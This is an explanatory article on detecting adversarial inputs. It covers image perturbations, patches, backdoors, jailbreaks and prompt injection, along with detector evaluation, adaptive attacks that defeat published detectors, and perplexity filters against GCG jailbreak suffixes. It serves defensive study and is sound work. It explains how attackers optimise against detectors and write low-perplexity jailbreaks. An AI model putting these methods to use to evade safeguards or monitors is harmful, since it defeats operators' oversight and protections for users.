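# Three Ways to Detect Adversarial Inputs: Signs of Known Attacks, Tests of Extracted Parts, and Unusual Activations

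## Adversarial inputs, detectors and three kinds of evidence

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has made or altered so that a machine-learning model gives an output its operator does not want. It may be a photograph with a faint layer of noise, a road sign with stickers on it, or a web page with a hidden sentence that a chatbot will read. The operator can retrain the model until such inputs stop working, or leave the model as it is and add a detector, a program that examines each input and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Detectors appeal to operators because they can be added to systems already in use, but they have performed much worse against attackers who prepared for them than against those who did not.

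Much of the current vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks and mitigations.

### Classifiers, layers and activations

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier computes a score for every class it knows, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and outputs the class with the highest. Most of the classifiers in this field are neural networks, which do the computation in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes every sum through a simple non-linear function:

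$$h_l = \varphi(W_l\,h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

The input $x$ is $h_0$. Training sets the weights $W_l$ and $b_l$. The function $\varphi$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in $h_l$ are the activations of layer $l$, and they change with the input while the weights stay fixed.

In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the activations of a layer form a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map records where some pattern occurs in the picture, such as an edge in an early layer or perhaps something like a wheel or an ear in a late one. A large language model also works in layers, but on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It outputs probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and repeats. At each layer it has a list of activations for every token. Whoever hosts a model can read all of these numbers, but a customer who queries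 it usually sees only the output.

### Four kinds of adversarial input

The most studied kind of adversarial input is made by a small perturbation. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe it as a slight change from $x$ to $x'$ that changes the output of the model $f$, so that $f(x) \neq f(x')$. The size of the perturbation is often measured by the largest change to any single pixel, with a limit written $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Other measures count the altered pixels or take the Euclidean distance between $x$ and $x'$.

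Finding the perturbation is a matter of calculus. A developer who trains a network computes how to change the weights so that the loss, a measure of error, goes down. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how to change the pixels so that the loss goes up. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the permitted distance. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that still does the job, trading the size of the perturbation against how firmly the model gives the wrong answer. An attacker without the weights can estimate gradients from the model's answers, and Vassilev and colleagues put the cost of recent methods at typically under 1,000 queries.

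An adversarial patch changes only a small region of an image. The attacker makes the patch as conspicuous as necessary and optimises it over many images, so that it changes the classifier's output wherever it appears. If $x$ is the original image, $p$ is the patch pattern, and the mask $m$ is one inside the region and zero outside, the altered image is $(1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$, where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Attackers can print patches and use them in the physical world. Related attacks have used printed spectacle frames against face recognition and black and white stickers against a road-sign classifier. Attackers optimise such objects over a range of simulated viewing conditions so that they still work when the angle or lighting changes.

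A backdoor attack looks similar to an adversarial patch, but it exploits a weakness that someone put into the model rather than one the model already had. In BadNets, the 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues that began this line of work, the attacker stamps a small pattern, called the trigger, on some of the training images and relabels those images with a class of the attacker's choice. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns any image with the trigger to the chosen class. Later triggers include sunglasses and earrings, patterns blended across the whole picture, and patterns that change with the input. A defender who sees a bright square in the corner of an image may not be able to tell whether it is a patch or a trigger.

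Hostile text is the newest kind of adversarial input. A jailbreak is a prompt in which the user tries to get past a language model's restrictions, for instance by assigning the model a role, encoding the request, or adding a string of tokens that an optimiser has tuned until the reply begins with "Sure". In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user. The attacker plants instructions in a document, email or web page for someone else's model to read. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this attack is possible because language models take data and instructions through the same channel.

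### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Almost every detector computes a score $s(x)$, which should be high for attacks and low for clean inputs, and flags $x$ when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ raises both the true positive rate, which is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake.

Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under it, AUROC, summarises the detector's performance in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn clean input, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

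AUROC can hide large differences between detectors. Two hypothetical detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.9. The first scores 90% of attacks above every clean input and the rest below them all, so it can catch 90% of attacks without a false alarm. The second scores every attack above 90% of clean inputs and below the remaining 10%, so it catches nothing until the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of ordinary traffic. For a system with many users, only the left-hand edge of the curve, where false alarms are rare, is of much use.

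The reason is that attacks are rare too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are clean. The detector flags 99 of the attacks and 9,999 of the clean inputs. Of its 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, which is just under 1%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of attacks among all inputs, the share of alarms that are real is

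$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. Catching the hundredth attack would hardly change the result. To make half of the alarms real, the operator would have to bring the false positive rate down from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand. How much this matters depends on what an alarm sets off. A second, slower check can absorb 10,000 alarms, but a policy of blocking every flagged user probably cannot.

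An attacker who can keep trying may get past even a detector with a high true positive rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of evading detection, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can change

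Those rates are meaningful only with a description of the attacker. For detectors, it helps to separate three levels of attacker knowledge.

An attacker who does not know about the detector targets only the model and evades the detector only by luck. A better-informed attacker knows that a detector exists and roughly how it works, but does not have its parameters. This attacker can train a copy on similar data and find an attack that defeats it. The same attack may also defeat the original detector, because attacks on one model often work on another.

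The fully adaptive attacker knows everything, including the weights and the threshold, and looks for an input that fools model and detector together:

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{target}}(x') + \lambda \max\big(0,\, s(x')-\tau\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$$

The first term is small when the model gives the output the attacker wants. The second is zero once the score falls below the threshold, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attacker can therefore optimise against the detector as well as the model. If part of the detector has no usable gradient, the attacker can replace that part with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This technique has broken several defences.

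The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues divides attacks slightly differently, into white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, black-box attacks, made with little or none, and gray-box attacks in between. It counts adaptive attacks as white-box. These terms can obscure whether the attacker knows about the detector. An experimenter may give the attacker every weight of the classifier without revealing that a detector exists, so the results don't show how the detector performs against an attacker who knows about it. According to the taxonomy, researchers have often published defences after weak tests of this sort, and stronger attacks have then broken them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defences with attacks designed for each. The taxonomy also cites work in which Tramèr found that detecting adversarial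 examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

Few real attackers have access to a model's weights, which is a fair objection to adaptive tests. One case in the taxonomy supports it. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing pages and found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not run an optimiser. A detector that stops only unprepared attackers would have had some value there. But that value can fade once attackers have reason to study the detector. A published test against unprepared attackers doesn't show how quickly this would happen, whereas an adaptive test shows how the detector performs in the worst case.

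*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's systematisation of attacks on explanation methods, distinguishes between attackers who manipulate the input, those who manipulate the model, and those who control the whole system around it. An attacker can manipulate the model by poisoning its training data, training it under contract, or publishing weights that others download. Because a buyer will test the manipulated model, Noppel and Wressnegger require its accuracy to stay within a small margin of an unmanipulated model's. Backdoors require access to both the model and the input, since someone has to plant the association and someone has to present the trigger.

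This difference matters a lot for detectors, because many of them learn what is normal by running clean data through the model they protect. An attacker who trained that model may also have influenced what the detector treats as normal.

### Explanations of a model's output

Several detectors rely on explanations. In this literature, an explanation is a set of scores that indicate how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heatmap. The explanation methods used here are post-hoc, meaning they run on a trained model, one input at a time, separately from the prediction.

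The simplest attribution method is gradient saliency, $g(f,x) = \nabla_x f(x)$, which scores each pixel by how strongly a tiny change to it would change the output. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It treats the features of an input as players who jointly produce the output, and scores each feature by its average contribution when added to groups of the other features. Since the number of groups doubles with every added feature, practical versions generally estimate the average or exploit the model's structure.

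Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues devised for image networks, works from a late convolutional layer. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer, $y^c$ the network's score for class $c$ before conversion to a probability, and $Z$ the number of cells in a map. The method first gives each map a weight, the average gradient of the class score with respect to the cells of that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

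It then adds up the maps with these weights and discards whatever is negative:

$$H^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c\, A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

A cell lights up when it contains patterns that favour the class. Suppose a layer has two maps with weights 2 and −1. A cell with activations 3 and 1 gets $2 \cdot 3 - 1 = 5$. A cell with activations 0 and 4 gets −4, which becomes zero. The heatmap is coarse because late layers are small. In a common network with images 224 pixels wide, the last grid is seven cells by seven, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The heatmap can therefore show where a patch is, but it is far too coarse to outline a faint perturbation.

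These methods are separate from the model, which is convenient because they can be applied to nearly any network. The separation is also a weakness, because an explanation can differ from what the model computed. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that an attacker can exploit this gap to make the explanation disagree with the prediction.

### Three families of detector

Noppel and Wressnegger describe three approaches to detecting adversarial inputs, which they note may overlap. The most useful way to tell them apart is by the assumptions each requires about the attack.

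A known-attack detector relies on the next attack resembling earlier ones. The defender collects examples and trains a second classifier to separate them from clean inputs, or writes a rule from a description, such as that text from an optimiser tends to look like gibberish. Antivirus software has long worked in a similar way, with similar strengths. Such a detector can take little compute and be very accurate on attacks like those it was built for. It can fail when the attacker changes method, and the attacker has a reason to choose exactly the methods missing from the defender's collection.

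Component tests assume that the harmful part of an input will also work on other inputs. The defender cuts out a suspicious part, puts it into clean data and measures the effect, as SentiNet does with image regions. The defender needs no examples of earlier attacks. Patches and fixed triggers fit the assumption well, since an attacker wants them to work on any input. Faint noise tailored to one photograph fits it badly, because the noise covers the whole image and usually has little effect on other images. The test is also slow, since trying one extracted region on a hundred clean images takes a hundred further runs of the model.

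Activation detectors could catch attacks that resemble no known attack and have no part to extract, if those attacks leave the model in an unusual internal state. When an image looks like a dog to people but the model classifies it as a cat, its representation must shift from dog to cat somewhere between the first layer and the last, and the activations along the way may differ from those that real cats produce. The simplest version of the method needs only clean data. The defender records ordinary activations and flags any input whose activations lie far from them. But unusual inputs are often harmless, such as a blurred photograph or text in a rare language, and at a realistic base rate of attacks they could cause most of the alarms. An attack also need not produce unusual activations. An attacker who can compute gradients can add a term to the attack's objective that keeps the activations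 ordinary.

The families overlap in practice. Noppel and Wressnegger classify detectors by Metzen, Ma and Lee, each with colleagues, as using indicators of known attacks, although all three read the model's intermediate activations. This classification makes sense because each detector can learn from examples of attacks which patterns of activation to flag, so it depends on the next attack resembling those examples, whatever part of the system it reads. All three families can also use explanations. A defender can train a classifier on the heatmaps of known attacks, use a heatmap to choose which region to cut out for a component test, or use explanations to pick which neurons to watch. Each of these designs keeps its family's assumption and adds another, that the explanation is accurate on inputs an attacker has prepared. The added assumption is risky because attackers can forge explanations.

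## A detector trained on known attacks, and how it fared when re-tested

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence built one of the first detectors of adversarial inputs. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, they attached a small neural network to an image classifier and trained the network to tell clean images from attacked ones. They had in mind partly autonomous systems, which could switch to human control after an alarm. It is a known-attack detector, and other researchers re-tested it under harder conditions within months.

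### How the detector works

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as truck and airplane. Metzen and colleagues first trained a 32-layer classifier in the usual way, and it reached 91.3% accuracy on clean test images. They then attacked every training image with one chosen method, so that each clean image $x_i$ had an attacked twin $x_i'$. Finally they froze the classifier's weights and trained the detector alone. The detector takes the activations of one layer of the classifier as its input and outputs $p(x)$, an estimate of the probability that the image is adversarial. Over $n$ pairs of images, training minimises

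$$-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)+\log p(x_i')\Big]$$

Each term is close to zero when the detector is confident and right, and grows without limit as it becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Both images in a pair show the same object, so the detector can't tell them apart by recognising the object and has to find traces of the perturbation. Freezing the classifier's weights leaves its answers unchanged.

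Metzen and colleagues attached the detector at several depths. A middle layer worked best for the fast gradient sign method and an iterative version of it. At that layer the network has computed fairly abstract features, but its feature maps still have the full resolution of the image. A later layer worked better for DeepFool, an attack that moves an image step by step towards the nearest boundary between classes. At any depth, such a detector is tied to one classifier. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that replacing the classifier may change the number and distribution of the values the detector receives.

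The results looked good for 2017. Metzen and colleagues tested the detector on an even mixture of clean and attacked images, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%, although people could see no difference between the clean and attacked images. On larger photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the detector's accuracy was at least 85% except against a weak version of one iterative attack, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on a stronger version of that attack detected the weak one with 78% accuracy, so the weak attack did leave detectable traces that the detector trained on it had not learned to recognize.

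Metzen and colleagues suggest that such small changes are detectable because an attack pushes an image slightly away from the region where natural images lie, towards a nearby class boundary. In their view, a detector can learn the directions of these pushes if they are consistent across attacks. They acknowledge that an attack that varied irregularly among many possible perturbations would be hard to detect. If this explanation is right, the detector depends on regularities in particular attack algorithms, which an attacker can change.

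They also tested an attacker who has the detector's weights and tries to fool both the detector and the classifier. At some settings of this attack, the original detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's fell below 30%. They then trained a hardened detector on new attacks of this kind, generated throughout training as the detector changed. Its accuracy stayed above 70% at every setting they tried. This was a real improvement, but 70% accuracy on an even mix of clean and adversarial images is low for an alarm. At that accuracy, if the errors were split equally between the two kinds of image, the detector would flag 30% of clean images.

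### The 2017 re-test of ten detectors

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They rebuilt most of them because the code for seven was not public. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and tested each detector against up to three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one partly informed about it and one fully informed. They recorded how often the attacks succeeded and how far the attacked images were from the originals. The distance matters because a detector that forces the attacker to make visible changes is somewhat useful even when the attack succeeds.

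Carlini and Wagner first confirmed that the detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of attacks made with the fast gradient sign method and another simple method. They then tried the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, still without trying to evade detection. The best detector they managed to train caught 81% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. With one attack per 10,000 inputs, as in the earlier invented example, only about one alarm in 3,500 would be real. They found the detector very sensitive to the choice of optimiser and starting values, so training difficulties may explain some of this poor result, but a defender would face the same difficulties.

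The fully informed attacker defeated the detector completely. The average distance between the attacked images and the originals had to rise from 0.169 to 0.227, but this 34% increase was still far too small to see. The attacker did not even need to know the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a detector on each half, and gave the attacker only the first detector. Attacks that beat it also beat the second 84% of the time, or 98% with 28% more distortion. These transfer results are for MNIST, although Metzen and colleagues had worked with colour photographs. Carlini and Wagner report no test of the hardened detector, so the only evidence for its 70% comes from the original paper.

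Two similar detectors, by Grosse and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues, suggest that better training examples would not have stopped an attacker who adjusts the attack to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner trained both detectors on their own strong attack, using MNIST, and the detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of new attacks of the same kind. When the attacker took the detector into account, the attack succeeded every time, with only 10 to 13% more distortion. On CIFAR-10 the two detectors were poor even against an attacker unaware of them, flagging 40% of clean images in order to catch 70% of attacks.

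Another detector relied on a peculiarity of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary, ordered from most variation to least. Attacked MNIST digits had unusually large values in the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit, where a clean image's pixels are nearly always zero and an attack usually leaves faint marks. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

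Against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their papers had suggested, and none stopped the fully informed one. The most resistant was a method by Feinman and colleagues that runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flags inputs on which the answers vary. Beating it on CIFAR-10 took about five times the usual distortion, though people still couldn't see the changes. The first informed attack on this method failed, and the detector caught 60% of the attempts. Carlini and Wagner worked out why, redesigned the attack, and succeeded 98% of the time. A detector may therefore survive an informed attack only because the attack was poorly designed.

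Carlini and Wagner found that detectors that used a second neural network, as Metzen and colleagues' did, were the least effective. They advised researchers to test against strong attacks, to attack the detector itself, to test on more datasets than MNIST, to publish code, and to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Most of the papers they examined had followed none of this advice.

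### How much depends on the training attack

An attacker can evade a detector without studying it if switching to another attack is enough. Metzen and colleagues had already found signs of this problem. On the ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method was 89% accurate on that attack and 61% accurate on one version of DeepFool. Detectors generally transferred well between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. The evidence was mixed on whether to train on the strongest attack available. Detectors trained on DeepFool worked well against the other attacks on ImageNet but poorly on CIFAR-10.

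*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) reports a more extreme drop. One of its comparison detectors uses local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's activations are spaced among their neighbours, and learns from attacked examples which values to flag. Trained on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and tested on MNIST, it had an AUROC of 91.18% against FGSM and 29.05% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Guessing would give 50%, so at 29.05% the detector usually rated a clean image as more suspicious than an attacked one.

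Changing the attack explains only part of the gap between those two numbers. The same detector scored only 68.46 against the Carlini–Wagner attack even when trained on it, so much of the drop from 91 would have happened anyway. The attack also succeeded on just 3.9% of MNIST images, because Nakka and Salzmann ran it against a modified classifier that was hard to fool in this way, so the result may depend on a few unusual cases. CIFAR-10 gives better evidence because the attack succeeded there almost every time. The table compares the detector's scores when trained on FGSM with its scores when trained on the attack it was tested against.

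| Images | Attack in the test | AUROC, trained on FGSM | AUROC, trained on the test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 91.18 | 91.18 |
| MNIST | Iterative, version a | 65.48 | 61.90 |
| MNIST | Iterative, version b | 64.42 | 75.61 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 29.05 | 68.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 89.26 | 89.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative, version a | 66.55 | 85.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative, version b | 68.33 | 82.79 |
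| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 66.05 | 93.17 |

On CIFAR-10, the mismatch lowers scores by 14 to 27 points. Nakka and Salzmann's own detector, which compares the input with a typical image of the predicted class, transferred much better, scoring at least 86.90 on CIFAR-10 against every attack they tried. But a Carlini–Wagner attack with full access to the detector succeeded every time on MNIST. Retraining the detector on such attacks cut the success rate to 8%. A detector can therefore transfer well to other standard attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

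Some papers report a weaker test, in which the detector is trained on a mixture of attacks and then tested on each one. A proper test includes at least one attack that was left out of training. *NeuroTrace* (2026) includes the weaker test but explicitly declines to call the result "attack-agnostic", because the detector was trained on every attack in the test.

Recent detectors often do better on that test. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained only on the fast gradient sign method had an average accuracy of 99.80% on other attacks that use gradients in similar ways. On TIPIM, a less similar attack, its macro-F1 was 84.39%. (Macro-F1 is the average across classes of a score that combines missed cases with false alarms.) *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy on four held-out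 attacks after training on two others. Under the same conditions, two of the four older methods in its comparison scored between 45% and 60%, while another did about as well as the new detector, and slightly better on one attack.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) shows most clearly the difference between facing new attacks and facing informed attackers. Its detector uses a vision-language model, which can score how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector scores the image against a fixed set of general descriptions and condenses the scores into 43 numbers, including how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then classifies the image from these numbers. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was about 98 to 100 for attacks the detector had trained on, and 90 to 98 for other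 attacks after training on projected gradient descent alone. When the attacks took the detector into account, the average fell to 79.3, still about ten points above the best of four older measures tested the same way. Even the high scores leave many false alarms. In one test without an informed attacker, an AUROC of 98.70 corresponded to catching 92.85% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

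### Naming the attack

If attack algorithms leave different traces, a detector might be able to tell which one an attacker used. Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples*, built a system called DeClaW to do this. It measures how far each of 40,960 activations at one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier lies from its usual value, then summarises the results in 176 numbers, such as how many activations are unusually low and how far the unusual ones deviate in total. A second network uses these numbers to label the image as clean or as the product of a particular attack.

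DeClaW detected 96% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 7% of clean ones. It classified attacks with about 93% accuracy, but only after Manohar-Alers and colleagues had merged 11 attacks into six groups. They grouped attacks that the system often confused, which raised the score by counting those confusions as correct. One group contains six of the 11, including Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and an attack that uses no gradients. Projected gradient descent and the basic iterative method went into separate groups, even though they are nearly the same algorithm. The system may therefore be recognising the default settings of the software that produced the attacks as much as the methods themselves.

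From a flag alone, an operator learns only to distrust an input. Identifying the attack could help the operator choose a response, since a repair that removes one kind of perturbation may do nothing against another. It could also help an investigator connect incidents that involved the same tool. Manohar-Alers and colleagues suggest attack-specific countermeasures as possible later work but did not test any. DeClaW also has no label for attacks outside its list, so it would have to mislabel a new one as clean or as a known attack. Manohar-Alers and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the system. They argue that a company could use it for analysis while keeping it secret, which would make an informed attack harder. Secrecy gives less protection if an attacker can train a similar system, as Carlini and Wagner's experiment with split data suggests.

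### Whether detection is easier than classification

Researchers build all of these detectors in the hope that detecting an attack is easier than resisting it. A robust classifier has to give the right answer on an attacked image, whereas a detector can refuse to answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a good detector can turn it into a good classifier for perturbations half as large, given enough computing time, so the advantage is smaller than it seems.

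Let $D$ be a classifier and detector combined, which outputs either a class or $\bot$, meaning that it rejects the input. Let $d$ measure the distance between two inputs. $D$ is robust at radius $\epsilon$ on a clean image $x$ of class $y$ if it meets two conditions:

$$D(x)=y \qquad\text{and}\qquad D(\hat{x})\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ whenever } d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon$$

It must classify the clean image correctly, and it must either correctly classify or reject each perturbed version. Without the first condition, a detector could succeed by rejecting everything.

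We can use $D$ to build a classifier $C$ that always outputs a class. Given an input $z$, $C$ first runs $D$. If $D$ outputs a class, $C$ outputs the same class. If $D$ rejects $z$, $C$ searches the points within distance $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for a point $z'$ that $D$ accepts, and outputs $D(z')$. If there is no such point, $C$ picks a class at random.

Suppose that $D$ is robust at radius $\epsilon$ on $x$, and that an attacker has moved $x$ to some $z$ no further than $\epsilon/2$ away. If $D$ accepts $z$, its answer must be $y$, because $z$ is well within the radius at which $D$ makes no mistakes. If $D$ rejects $z$, the search is certain to find something, because the clean image $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and $D$ accepts it. The search may find some other point $z'$ first. But the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, so

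$$d(x,z')\le d(x,z)+d(z,z')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

So $z'$ is also within radius $\epsilon$ of $x$. $D$ accepts $z'$, so it must also classify $z'$ as $y$. In every case, $C$ outputs the correct class without guessing. $C$ is therefore robust at radius $\epsilon/2$ on every image where $D$ is robust at radius $\epsilon$, and it makes no more errors on clean images than $D$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

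A similar argument works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified point within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If an attacked image at distance $\epsilon$ from the original passed this check with the wrong class, the point halfway between them would also have the wrong class. That is impossible, because the halfway point is only $\epsilon/2$ from the original, where the classifier makes no mistakes. The detector may reject more clean images than the classifier would misclassify, a drawback the first construction does not have.

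Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to eight steps. A claim that a detector has 90% robust accuracy at that radius would shock few readers. By the theorem, however, such a detector yields a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, where the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at the time. Readers would doubt a claim to have built that classifier, so they should be equally sceptical of the claim about the detector.

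$C$ could never run in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at a radius of 4/255 each can take up to nine values, so an exhaustive search would cover as many as $9^{3072}$ images. Cleverer searches offer no guarantee, because a neural network has no simple structure for them to exploit. The theorem may therefore show only that unlimited computing power could make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr accepts this possibility but sees little sign of it, because robust classifiers seem to be short of data rather than computation. On CIFAR-10 they can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images and still do much worse on new ones. The construction needs no additional training data, and nobody knows how to gain that much robustness from extra computation alone. He therefore treats the theorem as a test of plausibility, which can raise doubts about a detector without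 proving that it fails.

He applied the test to 14 published detectors. For those with reported error rates, he estimated the minimum robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's error on clean images from 100%. In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any then known. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed robust accuracy of at least 75% for a CIFAR-10 detector at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The gap was much smaller for some detectors. For one by Feinman and colleagues, the implied accuracy was 43% and the best known was 36%.

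Raghuram and colleagues claimed that their detector worked on MNIST even when an attacker could change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could often replace a 3 with a real 8. Raghuram and colleagues had tested attacks designed for their detector, so the implausible result suggests that those attacks were too weak. Most of the other papers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr read their results as claims about the worst case, which is stronger than what they had measured. The detectors did catch those fixed attacks, and that narrower claim is consistent with the theorem.

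Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of their accuracy, fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both sizes were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Being able to refuse inputs let the detector withstand perturbations about twice as large with similar accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

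A factor of two may still be useful. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proves that under certain conditions a classifier that may reject inputs can have a smaller total loss than one that must always answer. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses a version of Tramèr's reverse construction to turn an ordinary classifier into one that can reject. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches as they are usually measured, which matters because patches are conspicuous attacks. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Patches are usually measured by the size of the block of altered pixels, which does not obey this rule, because two small patches in opposite corners of an image add up to a change that no small patch could make. So a detector could be far better at noticing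 patches than any classifier is at resisting them without contradicting the theorem.

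## Perplexity filters and planted trapdoors

The known-attack detector by Metzen and colleagues learns from a collection of attacks, but a defender can instead choose in advance which sign to look for. A perplexity filter protects a language model by detecting the strange text that some automated attacks produce. To protect an image classifier, the defender can deliberately train a weakness into it, called a trapdoor, so that attackers find it and leave a recognisable trace.

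### What perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, so a defender can use one to measure how predictable a piece of text is. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

This equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the $t$-th root of their product. If the mean is 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if it is 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. A text in which half the tokens have probability 0.1 and half have 0.001 has a perplexity of 100. The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

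Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, prompted this defence. GCG adds a string of tokens, often 20 of them, to the end of a harmful request. It repeatedly swaps tokens in this suffix and keeps swaps that make a compliant reply more likely. The objective doesn't reward grammar or meaning, so the search usually ends in a jumble of word fragments and punctuation to which a language model assigns very low probability.

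Perplexity measures how predictable text is, though, and meaningless text can be predictable. GCG's default starting suffix is a row of 20 exclamation marks. Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts that still contained it had perplexities below 18, because after a few exclamation marks another one is easy to predict.

A person can easily write a jailbreak that avoids high perplexity, because a prompt that asks the model to play a character with no restrictions is ordinary English. Some automated attacks also produce fluent text, for example by having a language model rewrite the prompt.

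### The 2023 tests

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. After they set aside the prompts that still ended in exclamation marks, all the rest were above 200. They compared the GCG prompts with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, including conversations, reading-comprehension questions and requests for code.

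Some of the ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. A single typo can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd", so a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would flag only the misspelled version.

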